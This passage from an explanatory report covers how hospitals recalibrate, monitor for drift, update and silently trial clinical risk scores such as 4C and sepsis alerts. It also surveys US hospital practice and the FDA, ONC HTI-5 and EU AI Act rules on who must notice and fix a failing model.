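The shift does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of patients' predicted risks. Adding the same amount to every patient's z preserves that order, and so does the logistic formula.

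At British death rates, the 4C Mortality Score would have predicted about twice as many deaths in Sassari in 2022 as occurred. Subtracting 1.02 from every patient's log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by 0.36, corrects this better than halving every risk would.

| 4C points | British death rate | After the shift | Died in Sassari |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 4–8 | 9.5% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
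| 9–14 | 32.8% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| 15 or more | 63.9% | 39.0% | 41.7% |

This calculation fits the shift to the same deaths that it then reproduces, so it doesn't show how well the corrected score would work on later patients. But it suggests that the error in Sassari was mostly a uniform change in the odds.

Correcting the slope as well helps when predictions are too extreme, as they were for the COVID-19 escalation score, which had a calibration slope of 0.68. With b = 0.68 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 90% falls to 82% and a predicted risk of 2% rises to 7%. Patients again stay in the same order as long as b is positive, so neither kind of recalibration could have improved the Massachusetts mortality model's ranking of patients under 50, which was little better than chance.

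Refitting can change the ranking, but it needs many more outcomes. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for every weight, so the 22 surgical deaths in Munich's first wave would support two weights. Refitting also cannot account for information that is missing from the model's inputs. The Western Cape model had no input for vaccination, so its developers would have had to rebuild it to include vaccination status, which they could do only if the hospitals had recorded it.

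### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If the hospital knows the new prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the intercept shift directly:

odds of the outcome given the readings = odds of the outcome overall × P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome)

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the readings are in patients with the outcome as in patients without it. If it stays the same, only the overall odds need correcting:

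a = ln(new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)) − ln(old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence))

When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the log-odds change by a = −2.944 + 1.386, or about −1.56. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Adding a gives −2.41, an adjusted risk of about 8%.

The correction assumes that patients with the outcome look the same as before, and that patients without it do too. A new disease usually changes both groups. Suppose that in ordinary times 60% of patients who will deteriorate breathe fast, compared with 15% of those who won't, a likelihood ratio of 4. If 20% of all patients deteriorate, a patient who breathes fast has a 50% risk. If a respiratory epidemic raises the overall share to 40%, the correction raises the estimated risk for that patient to 73%. But many people with the new infection breathe fast and recover. If fast breathing now occurs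 in 70% of those who deteriorate and 30% of those who don't, the likelihood ratio is only 2.3 and the true risk is 61%.

Hospitals seldom know the new prevalence in the first weeks of a surge. They can estimate it from the share of patients the score flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%, a score that flags 17.25% of patients implies a prevalence of 5%. This estimate requires no outcome data, but it relies on the same assumption. In the earlier example of a respiratory epidemic, sensitivity rose to 70%, specificity fell to 70% and the score flagged 38% of patients. The formula would give a prevalence of 51%, although the actual prevalence was still 20%.

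### Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Monitoring software can look for drift in a model's inputs or in its predictions, and neither requires waiting for outcomes. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the general test as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

The software compares the distribution of the data in a recent window, P_cur, with the distribution in a reference period, P_ref. It raises an alarm when the distance between them, δ, reaches a threshold, ε. For a single input such as pulse, δ could be the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.

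A test that compares a model's inputs or predictions over time can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as more young patients whose risks the model predicts correctly. It can also miss a dangerous change. If a new drug halves the odds of death but patients arrive with the same characteristics as before, the inputs and predictions stay the same, so the test can't detect that the predictions are now too high.

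Input monitoring works best for detecting faults in measurement. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a change in patients' latest lactate dehydrogenase results. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that investigators traced the change to a new testing kit, which Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March.

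The detection was real, but the researchers simulated its consequences by running the model on later records with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected results would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. The effect was small because this model gave the test little weight. The fault also spread slowly, because a chronic patient's old result stays in the record until the next blood test. In a hospital that changes suppliers during a shortage and tests inpatients daily, a new kit would affect nearly every score within days.

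A change in the data is a useful warning only if it tends to accompany a change in accuracy. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested this on 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on each year's patients to predict death in hospital and tested every model on every year. Separately, they measured how much the patient data differed between years and sorted the years into two clusters.

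The data and the models' performance both split at around 2014, probably because ICD-10 diagnosis codes replaced ICD-9. Models trained on data from one side of the split did best on patients from the same side. The change affected performance even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters to make the two systems comparable. The share of patients who died stayed stable throughout, so a hospital that monitored only its death rate would have missed the change.

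The association was statistically significant for nearly every measure of performance, but it depends on a single event. The test treats the 12 years as 12 separate observations, and it would find a significant association between any two measurements that each changed once at about the same time. The anonymised admission dates could also be wrong by up to a year. The study used completed records and ended before COVID-19, so it doesn't show that an alarm based on this method would go off in time during a surge.

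### Detecting drift from outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can measure accuracy directly. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small errors that would look like chance in any one week:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + observed − expected − k)

The expected number is the sum of the patients' predicted risks. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. Suppose a ward admits 100 patients a week and expects 10 to deteriorate, with k = 3 and h = 10. If overcrowding raises the true number to 17, the total typically rises by 4 a week (17 − 10 − 3) and passes the limit in the third week. A sicker mix of patients raises both the true number and the expected number, because the latter comes from the model, so it does not cause an alarm if the model has estimated their risks correctly.

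*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions a related method, the sequential probability-ratio test, which researchers have applied to past deaths in two British scandals, one over children's heart surgery in Bristol and the other over murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman. The paper proposes using such charts to monitor AI systems that check other clinical AI. It recommends reviewing the system and the case mix after an alarm, and warns that switching a system off may remove a safeguard.

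Setting the limit h involves the same trade-off as setting an alert threshold. *KAISEN* (2026) reports 48 runs in which researchers added drift to a stream of data and used CUSUM to track a measure of fairness between patient groups. With the limit at six standard deviations, the CUSUM chart missed the drift in 8 runs and raised 27 false alarms. No limit they tried caught the drift in every run. A limit of eight standard deviations produced no false alarms, but *KAISEN* cautions that a high limit can leave a degraded model scoring patients for longer. The errors depended heavily on the random seed, a number that varies the simulation. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three seeds and 7 of the 8 misses came from another. A hospital that sets its limit in a quiet period may therefore get a different error rate when its data become more variable, which is likely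 in a surge.

Monitoring for drift is less reliable when patient groups are small. Noori and colleagues used CUSUM to monitor the difference in AUROC between men and women for a model that predicts circulatory failure in the intensive care unit at Bern's university hospital. The difference reached 0.31 in one 18-day period, and the CUSUM value rose to 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225. It then fell back, and the researchers concluded that the period had probably included too few patients. They had also estimated normal variation from only two periods, so the limit was very uncertain.

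Outcomes also take time to observe. If the invented ward's model predicted death within 30 days instead of deterioration, the outcomes of patients admitted in the third week would not be complete until about 51 days after the surge began. By contrast, sepsis alerts in the 24 US hospitals had already surged three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. Incomplete outcomes bias the observed death rate, because a death is known at once while 30-day survival takes 30 days to confirm. Counting only patients with a confirmed outcome makes the rate look too high, and counting everyone still alive as a survivor makes it look too low.

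### Updating models on past records

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) combined drift detection and model updating in a simulation. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network recalculated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory tests and imaging reports. They trained the network on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on later patients.

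Comparing 91 inputs at once is difficult, so the detector instead compared a neural network's outputs from two periods. It measured the difference using maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when outputs within each period resemble one another more than they resemble outputs from the other period. The detector examined a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

The researchers found no shift when they compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones. With the 14-day window, they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A monthly or quarterly average could similarly hide a shift in the weeks when a hospital most needs a warning.

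The detector also picked up changes in the number of tests for D-dimer, a sign of blood clotting, and for BNP, a sign of heart strain. It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test. The paper contradicts itself on dates. One sentence places the change in BNP testing in 2015 and the change in D-dimer testing in 2018, but the paper then gives periods in the reverse order. The detected shifts coincided with lower accuracy in several groups. For patients with respiratory disease, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.12.

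To test updating, the researchers compared a model they left unchanged with versions they updated either at fixed intervals or only when the detector found a shift. Updating after a shift worked better than updating on a schedule. The best settings used patients from the previous 60 days, to give outcomes time to arrive, and allowed an update every 120 days, so a wave could be over before the next update.

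The paper reports that updating after a shift raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44, which is implausibly large. Even if the updated model had reached 0.90, the locked one would have scored 0.46, worse than chance. The paper's AUROCs for the main diagnosis groups run from 0.75 to 0.87, and the largest loss it reports in any group after a change in laboratory testing is 0.26. Its graph plots the daily change in AUROC and the average for each period, but the text doesn't give the separate AUROCs of the locked and updated models, which are needed to check the 0.44 figure. That number may be a misprint. The study gives some reason to think that updating helped, but no reliable estimate of how much.

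A simulation of sepsis prediction showed a more believable gain from retraining. It covered 112,972 stays at four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. Researchers trained a model made of decision trees on stays before July 2020, then retrained it after every 6,000 later stays, or about every two months. They tested each version on the next 6,000 stays. By the end, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.868 and the original's was 0.811. Some of this gain could come from having more data rather than newer data, because each retraining added new patients to the old ones. Updating a neural network on new patients alone gave mixed results and sometimes lowered the AUROC.

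The researchers used the same simulation to test a change in the definition of the outcome, sepsis. They took a model trained on the old definition and retrained it on a mixture of old patients with old labels and new patients with new labels. For most of the period, the retrained model did worse than the unchanged original. Relabelling all the past patients by the new definition solved this, with a final AUROC of 0.877 against 0.852. A hospital that changes how it defines deterioration in a surge, for instance because it now gives intensive care on ordinary wards, should also relabel its old records before it retrains its model.

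### Silent trials

A model that does well on past records may still fail on live data, so a hospital can first run a silent trial, with the output hidden from clinicians.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe how such a trial exposed a faulty model before it affected any patient. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery. It is unrelated to triage or surges, but the same fault could occur in any hospital software. The developers trained the model on images of 1,643 kidneys, then ran it silently on another 523 between August and December 2020.

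| Version | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side of the body added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With age, side and corrected image format | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on both sets of data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

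In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which gave the software different input even after the same preparation. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy.

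Changing the threshold or intercept could not have repaired a model with an AUROC of 0.50, so the team's search for a cause was more useful than recalibration would have been. Because they had used the first silent trial to find the fix, it was no longer an independent test, so they ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

Silent trials can miss faults. The Bern hospital changed its data system in 2024, so researchers tested their model on records from the new system and then ran it silently for a brief period before showing its alarms to doctors. After release, logs from 212 admissions showed that the model predicted lower risk when a patient's last lactate test was older. In patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk dropped from 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned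 this pattern because doctors retest patients who worry them. An earlier check had found only a small effect, but it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing. The error would be larger in a short-staffed unit that tests less often.

Comparing an updated model in a silent trial with an older one whose alerts staff can see is also biased against the older model. When staff act on an alert and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the alert counts as a false alarm. If the updated model didn't flag that patient, it is scored as correct, even though the patient was in danger. Hiding both models' output would make the comparison fair, but it would remove any protection the old alerts provide.

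### How updating can make a model worse

Small samples are the most immediate danger in a surge, because frequent updates on small batches may mostly reflect chance. If a hospital shifts the model's intercept on the basis of 20 outcomes, the 95% margin of error is at best a factor of 1.55 in the odds in either direction, so a calculated 50% rise in patients' odds of death could be due to chance alone. With 200 outcomes, the factor falls to 1.15.

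Updating can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new cases gets worse at assessing older kinds. Guan and colleagues point out that this harms future patients who resemble the old ones. For example, a model updated on wards full of COVID-19 patients might become worse at recognising heart failure. In Toronto, longer training at each update caused forgetting. In a separate experiment, adding more patients from community hospitals to the training data steadily reduced accuracy at academic hospitals. Developers can limit the problem by mixing old cases into the new data, penalising large changes to the weights or keeping part of the model fixed.

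A surge may end before the hospital finishes adapting to it. In the health system where the odds of death rose 2.64-fold in the winter of 2020 and then fell back, a model whose intercept still matched the peak would have predicted a 23% risk for a patient whose true risk was 10%. An intercept shift is easy to reverse, and a hospital could set it to expire. A hospital can undo a full retraining only if it kept the old version.

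It is sometimes reasonable not to retrain a model. In *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, Epifano, Glass and colleagues (2023) put two neural networks that predict death in intensive care into use in January 2021 and never retrained them. Patients' lactate and albumin readings differed from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023. One network also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and this was higher for the 2021 patients. The researchers say that the models kept their accuracy, but the two groups included only 59 and 25 patients, and the researchers recorded outcomes for 43 of them. These samples are too small to show that accuracy held or that the readings had returned to normal.

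Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a compromise between the old model and the new. Their method fits a separate model to each past period and one to recent patients, then forms mixtures of these models' weights. It discards mixtures that predict badly for recent patients whose data were not used to fit the models. It then uses the remaining mixtures to calculate a final set of weights that performs as well as possible in the worst case. For instance, if the weight for age was 0.03 in earlier years and 0.07 in the latest wave, the method might choose a value in between.

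One study tested its method on predictions of suicide risk in two American health systems, using records that included the change to ICD-10 and the pandemic. It reported that accuracy declined less from year to year than with competing methods. However, the method assumes that the future will roughly resemble some mixture of the past and present, so it might not prepare a model for a disease unlike any earlier one.

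The last danger is that the model learns from patients helped by its own alerts. In the earlier example, staff prevented half of the deteriorations among 240 flagged patients, so the recorded risk was 25% instead of 50%. If the hospital recalibrated the model to those records and reviewed only patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more, many of the 240 would no longer get a review, and their risk would return to 50%. The next update would raise their predictions again, but only after patients had been harmed.

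Alerts may change a model's inputs too. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of matched moments without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently. If the alarms did prompt some tests, the results would affect later predictions, and a retrained model might use its own past alarms as evidence of illness.

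### Updating in live care

The Toronto and sepsis studies updated models only on past records, where researchers could choose the best settings after the fact and no patient depended on the result. In real use, outcomes arrive late, someone has to approve and install each version, and staff have to learn that a score of 60 may no longer indicate the same risk as it did last week. Rules on changing an authorised model may also limit which updates a hospital can make.

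Hospitals change models that are already in use. Four health systems refitted the second version of Epic's sepsis model to their own patients, and staff then received its alerts. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when a doctor is usually at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. This changed the alert rule but not the model's predictions.

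None of these studies tested whether patients did better during a surge when a hospital updated its model than when it kept the old one. A trial could test this by randomly assigning wards to the old or the updated version. The randomised trial that includes the Bern model compares care with and without the model's alerts, not different versions of the model.

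## Surveys of hospital practice and official requirements

A hospital can fix a score only if someone notices the fault and has the authority to act. If a flu wave raises a hospital's deterioration alerts from 40 a day to 80 within a week, staff have to notice the change and decide whether to raise the alert threshold and whether to recalibrate the model. Surveys record how many American hospitals say they watch for such changes, and research checklists, device law and software rules assign some of the responsibility.

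### What American hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys every US hospital each year about its information technology, and the chief information officer typically responds. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Their analysis covered non-federal acute care hospitals, of which 58% responded in 2023 and 51% (2,253 hospitals) in 2024. They weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location between hospitals that responded and those that did not. They could not correct for a hospital's interest in the subject, and hospitals that use predictive models may be more willing to answer questions about them.

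In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used them to predict inpatients' risks. The survey also measured what share of their models hospitals had evaluated on their own data or their health system's.

| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
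| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 58% | 20% | 18% |

If the "don't know" answers are counted in the same total, as they seem to be, only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models, and many more said they didn't know.

Published figures for 2023 on how many hospitals checked their predictive models appear to conflict because analysts counted differently. Paige Nong and colleagues studied 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using models had checked accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Chang and colleagues, using the same survey, give 80% and 73%, but they include hospitals that had checked only a few models. When they count only hospitals that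 had checked all or most of their models, they get 63% and 44%, so Nong and colleagues probably used a similar cut-off.

Hospitals in a larger system report far more checking than independent ones. The table's rows on checks cover only hospitals that use models. Chang and colleagues do not label these figures as the share of hospitals that check all or most of their models, but the overall figures match that share.

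| 2024 | In a hospital system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 86% | 37% |
| Checked accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Checked bias | 62% | 31% |
| Evaluated or monitored after deployment | 62% | 38% |

Multiplying the rates of use and monitoring suggests that about 53% of system hospitals and 14% of independent ones use predictive models and monitor most of them. The gap in accuracy checks also widened; in 2023 the figures were 66% in systems and 44% in independent hospitals. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, monitor less than others (47% against 61%). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local checks were more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins and in those that had built their own models. Most small hospitals instead use models from their records supplier.

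Hospitals reported on their own work, and a "yes" can cover very different amounts of it. The survey gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, so a hospital could truthfully answer "yes" without ever having checked calibration. It could also have tested its appointment model but not its sepsis model. A hospital in a large system can count a test done elsewhere in the system, although accuracy can differ between its hospitals, as the Deterioration Index's did in Connecticut. The survey has no question about when the last check was done or what happened after a bad result. The American Hospital Association itself describes the depth of evaluation as uneven in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025).

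The survey also does not show who would act on the 80 alerts a day. Three quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Several reviewers may catch more faults, but a hospital could still have nobody authorized to change a threshold at night or on a weekend.

### What research checklists ask

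Hospitals that can't test a model themselves depend on published studies, and two checklists set out what those studies should contain. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. They should state which measures and plots they used to assess calibration, as well as discrimination. When they test a model on new patients, they should compare those patients with the ones used to develop it and report how performance varied between hospitals. If they recalibrated the model or updated it in another way, they should describe the change and give the updated model's results.

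*TRIPOD+AI* is only a reporting guideline. Researchers can meet its calibration item by publishing a plot that shows very poor calibration, and they can complete the checklist without testing the model in another hospital.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) designed *PROBAST+AI* to help readers judge a study's quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer would mark down an evaluation that reported an AUROC but not calibration, or that had too few patients with the outcome. Wynants and colleagues used an earlier version of the tool in their review of COVID-19 models.

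The reviewer also judges applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match those the reader cares about. This part is the most useful in a surge, because a study of a deterioration model in 2019 could have a low risk of bias and still provide little evidence about how the model would perform on wards full of influenza patients.

Neither checklist binds a hospital. Journals may ask researchers to follow *TRIPOD+AI*, but nobody has to repeat an evaluation when the patients change.

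### When the FDA treats a score as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026, and two of its officials explain the revision in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026):

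- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns of repeated measurements from a monitor.
- It works with the kind of medical information that clinicians normally discuss when they make decisions about a patient.
- It offers a health professional options or recommendations, without a specific diagnosis or instruction.
- It lets the professional check the basis of a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

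Software meant for urgent decisions is less likely to meet the last condition. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely more heavily on automated advice because they can't weigh other information. If software fails only the third condition, because it gives a single answer where only one is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

| Software | The FDA's position |
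|---|---|
| Searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis or stroke and alerts staff | Device |
| Analyses hourly pulse and oximeter readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Device |
| Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time readings to guide immediate escalation | Device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from the same data, with no such time limit | No enforcement planned |

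The FDA considers sepsis and deterioration alerts to be devices. None of the examples in its guidance is software that sorts patients on arrival at an emergency department, but such software would probably count as a device too, since a nurse has only a few minutes to act on the urgency level it assigns. The guidance doesn't apply to a nurse who works through the Emergency Severity Index from the handbook, because no software is involved.

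The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many of the FDA's existing policies remain, although the agency's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in regulation. The guidance isn't binding law, and the FDA can consider a kind of alert a device without having reviewed every such product in use.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has allowed an exception, the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, submitted with the device, the manufacturer describes the future changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The plan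 may allow different changes at different hospitals.

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer shift a model's intercept when the observed-to-expected ratio falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.25 across at least 200 outcomes. It could require the manufacturer to test the change on separate recent patients first and to have a way to restore the old version. If the manufacturer needed to add an input during a surge, such as a flu test result, it would need another review unless the plan also covered that change.

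### Federal transparency duties

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, ONC has required suppliers of certified software to disclose standard facts about the predictive tools they provide. These disclosures, which ONC calls "model cards", include the patients a tool is meant for, its known risks and any external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026).

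These duties end on 28 December 2026 under a rule known as HTI-5, which ONC published on 28 October as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule no longer requires suppliers to provide the facts on a model card, let users see and change them, or manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers may still have obligations under FDA rules, nondiscrimination laws and their contracts with hospitals.

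ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, but it did not change its plan for model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reason at the proposal stage was a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In the final rule, ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

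A hospital that wants the same facts in 2027 will have to ask for them. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) therefore advises hospitals to review their software contracts. A large hospital system can refuse to buy software without disclosure, but an independent hospital with 25 beds has much less bargaining power. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, though it is unclear whether it would require disclosure again.

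### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. Annex III, point 5(d) classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. This wording covers a machine-learned model that ranks patients arriving at the emergency department. It probably doesn't cover software that only adds up NEWS2 points, because the Act excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people.

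The duties for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage systems, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, to 2 August 2028.

Ward scores are more likely to come under the 2028 date. A sepsis or deterioration alert for patients already in hospital isn't clearly "emergency triage". But EU medical device law usually requires an independent assessor to approve software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions, and the AI Act classes AI devices that need such approval as high-risk. A triage model can also be a medical device, but its listing in Annex III is enough to make it high-risk, so its developer should plan for December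 2027. The developer can combine the paperwork for both laws and go through one assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most AI requirements for medical devices to device law, which would reduce the overlap.

Under the Act, the developer must test accuracy, manage risks, provide instructions and monitor the system after sale. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, watch how it works and tell the developer about problems. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

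### A flu wave doubles the alerts

The table applies each set of rules to the hospital whose alerts have risen from 40 a day to 80.

| | Who must notice? | Who may change the threshold? | Who may recalibrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules, if the score is a device | Nobody has to count alerts | The hospital, within the settings the manufacturer allows | The manufacturer, under an authorised plan or after any review the change needs |
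| ONC certification after 28 December 2026 | Nobody | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | The hospital and the developer | The hospital, within the instructions | The developer, if the original assessment covered the change |

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. The doubling of alerts is neither, so the hospital could comply with federal device rules even if nobody was tracking the number of alerts. The former ONC duties would not have helped much that week either, because suppliers had to review their risk information only once a year. A model card might have shown the hospital whether the developer had tested the model during a flu season.

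The EU duty to monitor comes closer to what the case requires, but the Act doesn't specify how quickly a hospital must spot a change in alerts. It also doesn't establish whether the extra alerts are a fault or a correct response to sicker patients.

A hospital that recalibrates a purchased model takes a legal risk. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. A change does not count as substantial if the developer planned for it in the original assessment. This exception works much like an American change control plan. US law is less clear about when a hospital that refits a model becomes its manufacturer.

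In the first week, a lack of data may be a bigger obstacle to recalibration than the law. If 10 patients a day deteriorate during the wave, the hospital has 70 outcomes after a week, and an intercept shift based on them has a margin of error of at least 26% in the odds. The hospital would need 20 days to reach the 200 outcomes in the example plan. It can change the threshold sooner, and can decide before the flu season who may change it, how far it may move and when the change expires. The University of Michigan's pause in April 2020 was a local decision of this kind.

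### The case for stricter duties and the case against

The surveys give one reason for stricter duties. Hospitals with the fewest resources check their models least, and they mostly use software from their records supplier. Requiring the supplier to test and disclose would cost far less than having each customer repeat the work. In a letter about ONC's proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. Few shoppers read every label, and the comparison suggests that disclosure could be useful even if most clinicians ignore it, since a hospital's AI committee may need it. ONC's evidence about clinical users does not address that possibility.

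Hospitals' own lobbying also weakens the claim that disclosure rules burden them. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model card requirements. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to them. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole would save more than $1.5 billion. Those savings would go first to software developers, and ONC assumes that developers will invest the money instead of lowering their prices.

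The case against legal requirements is stronger when they fall on hospitals. A 25-bed hospital where one patient a week deteriorates would need almost four years to collect 200 outcomes. A law that required the hospital to prove a model's calibration on its own patients would in effect forbid it to use one, and the hospital might return to a score that works less well. It could still count alerts every day and review the records of patients who died. The supplier or a regional network could measure calibration by pooling data from many small hospitals, although a pooled result can hide a model's failure in one of them.

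Stricter duties can also discourage updates. A developer whose change needs a new review may wait until several changes are ready, by which time the wave may have passed. Under the AI Act, systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a developer could avoid the duties for years by not improving an outdated triage model. Systems intended for public authorities eventually have to comply even without such a change.

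Change control plans are meant to solve this problem by moving the review to a quiet period, but they work only for foreseen changes. A developer can plan for a flu wave that raises the overall risk, because one occurs most winters. In early 2020 nobody could have specified how to adjust a model for COVID-19, and a plan broad enough to allow any adjustment would have given the FDA little to review.
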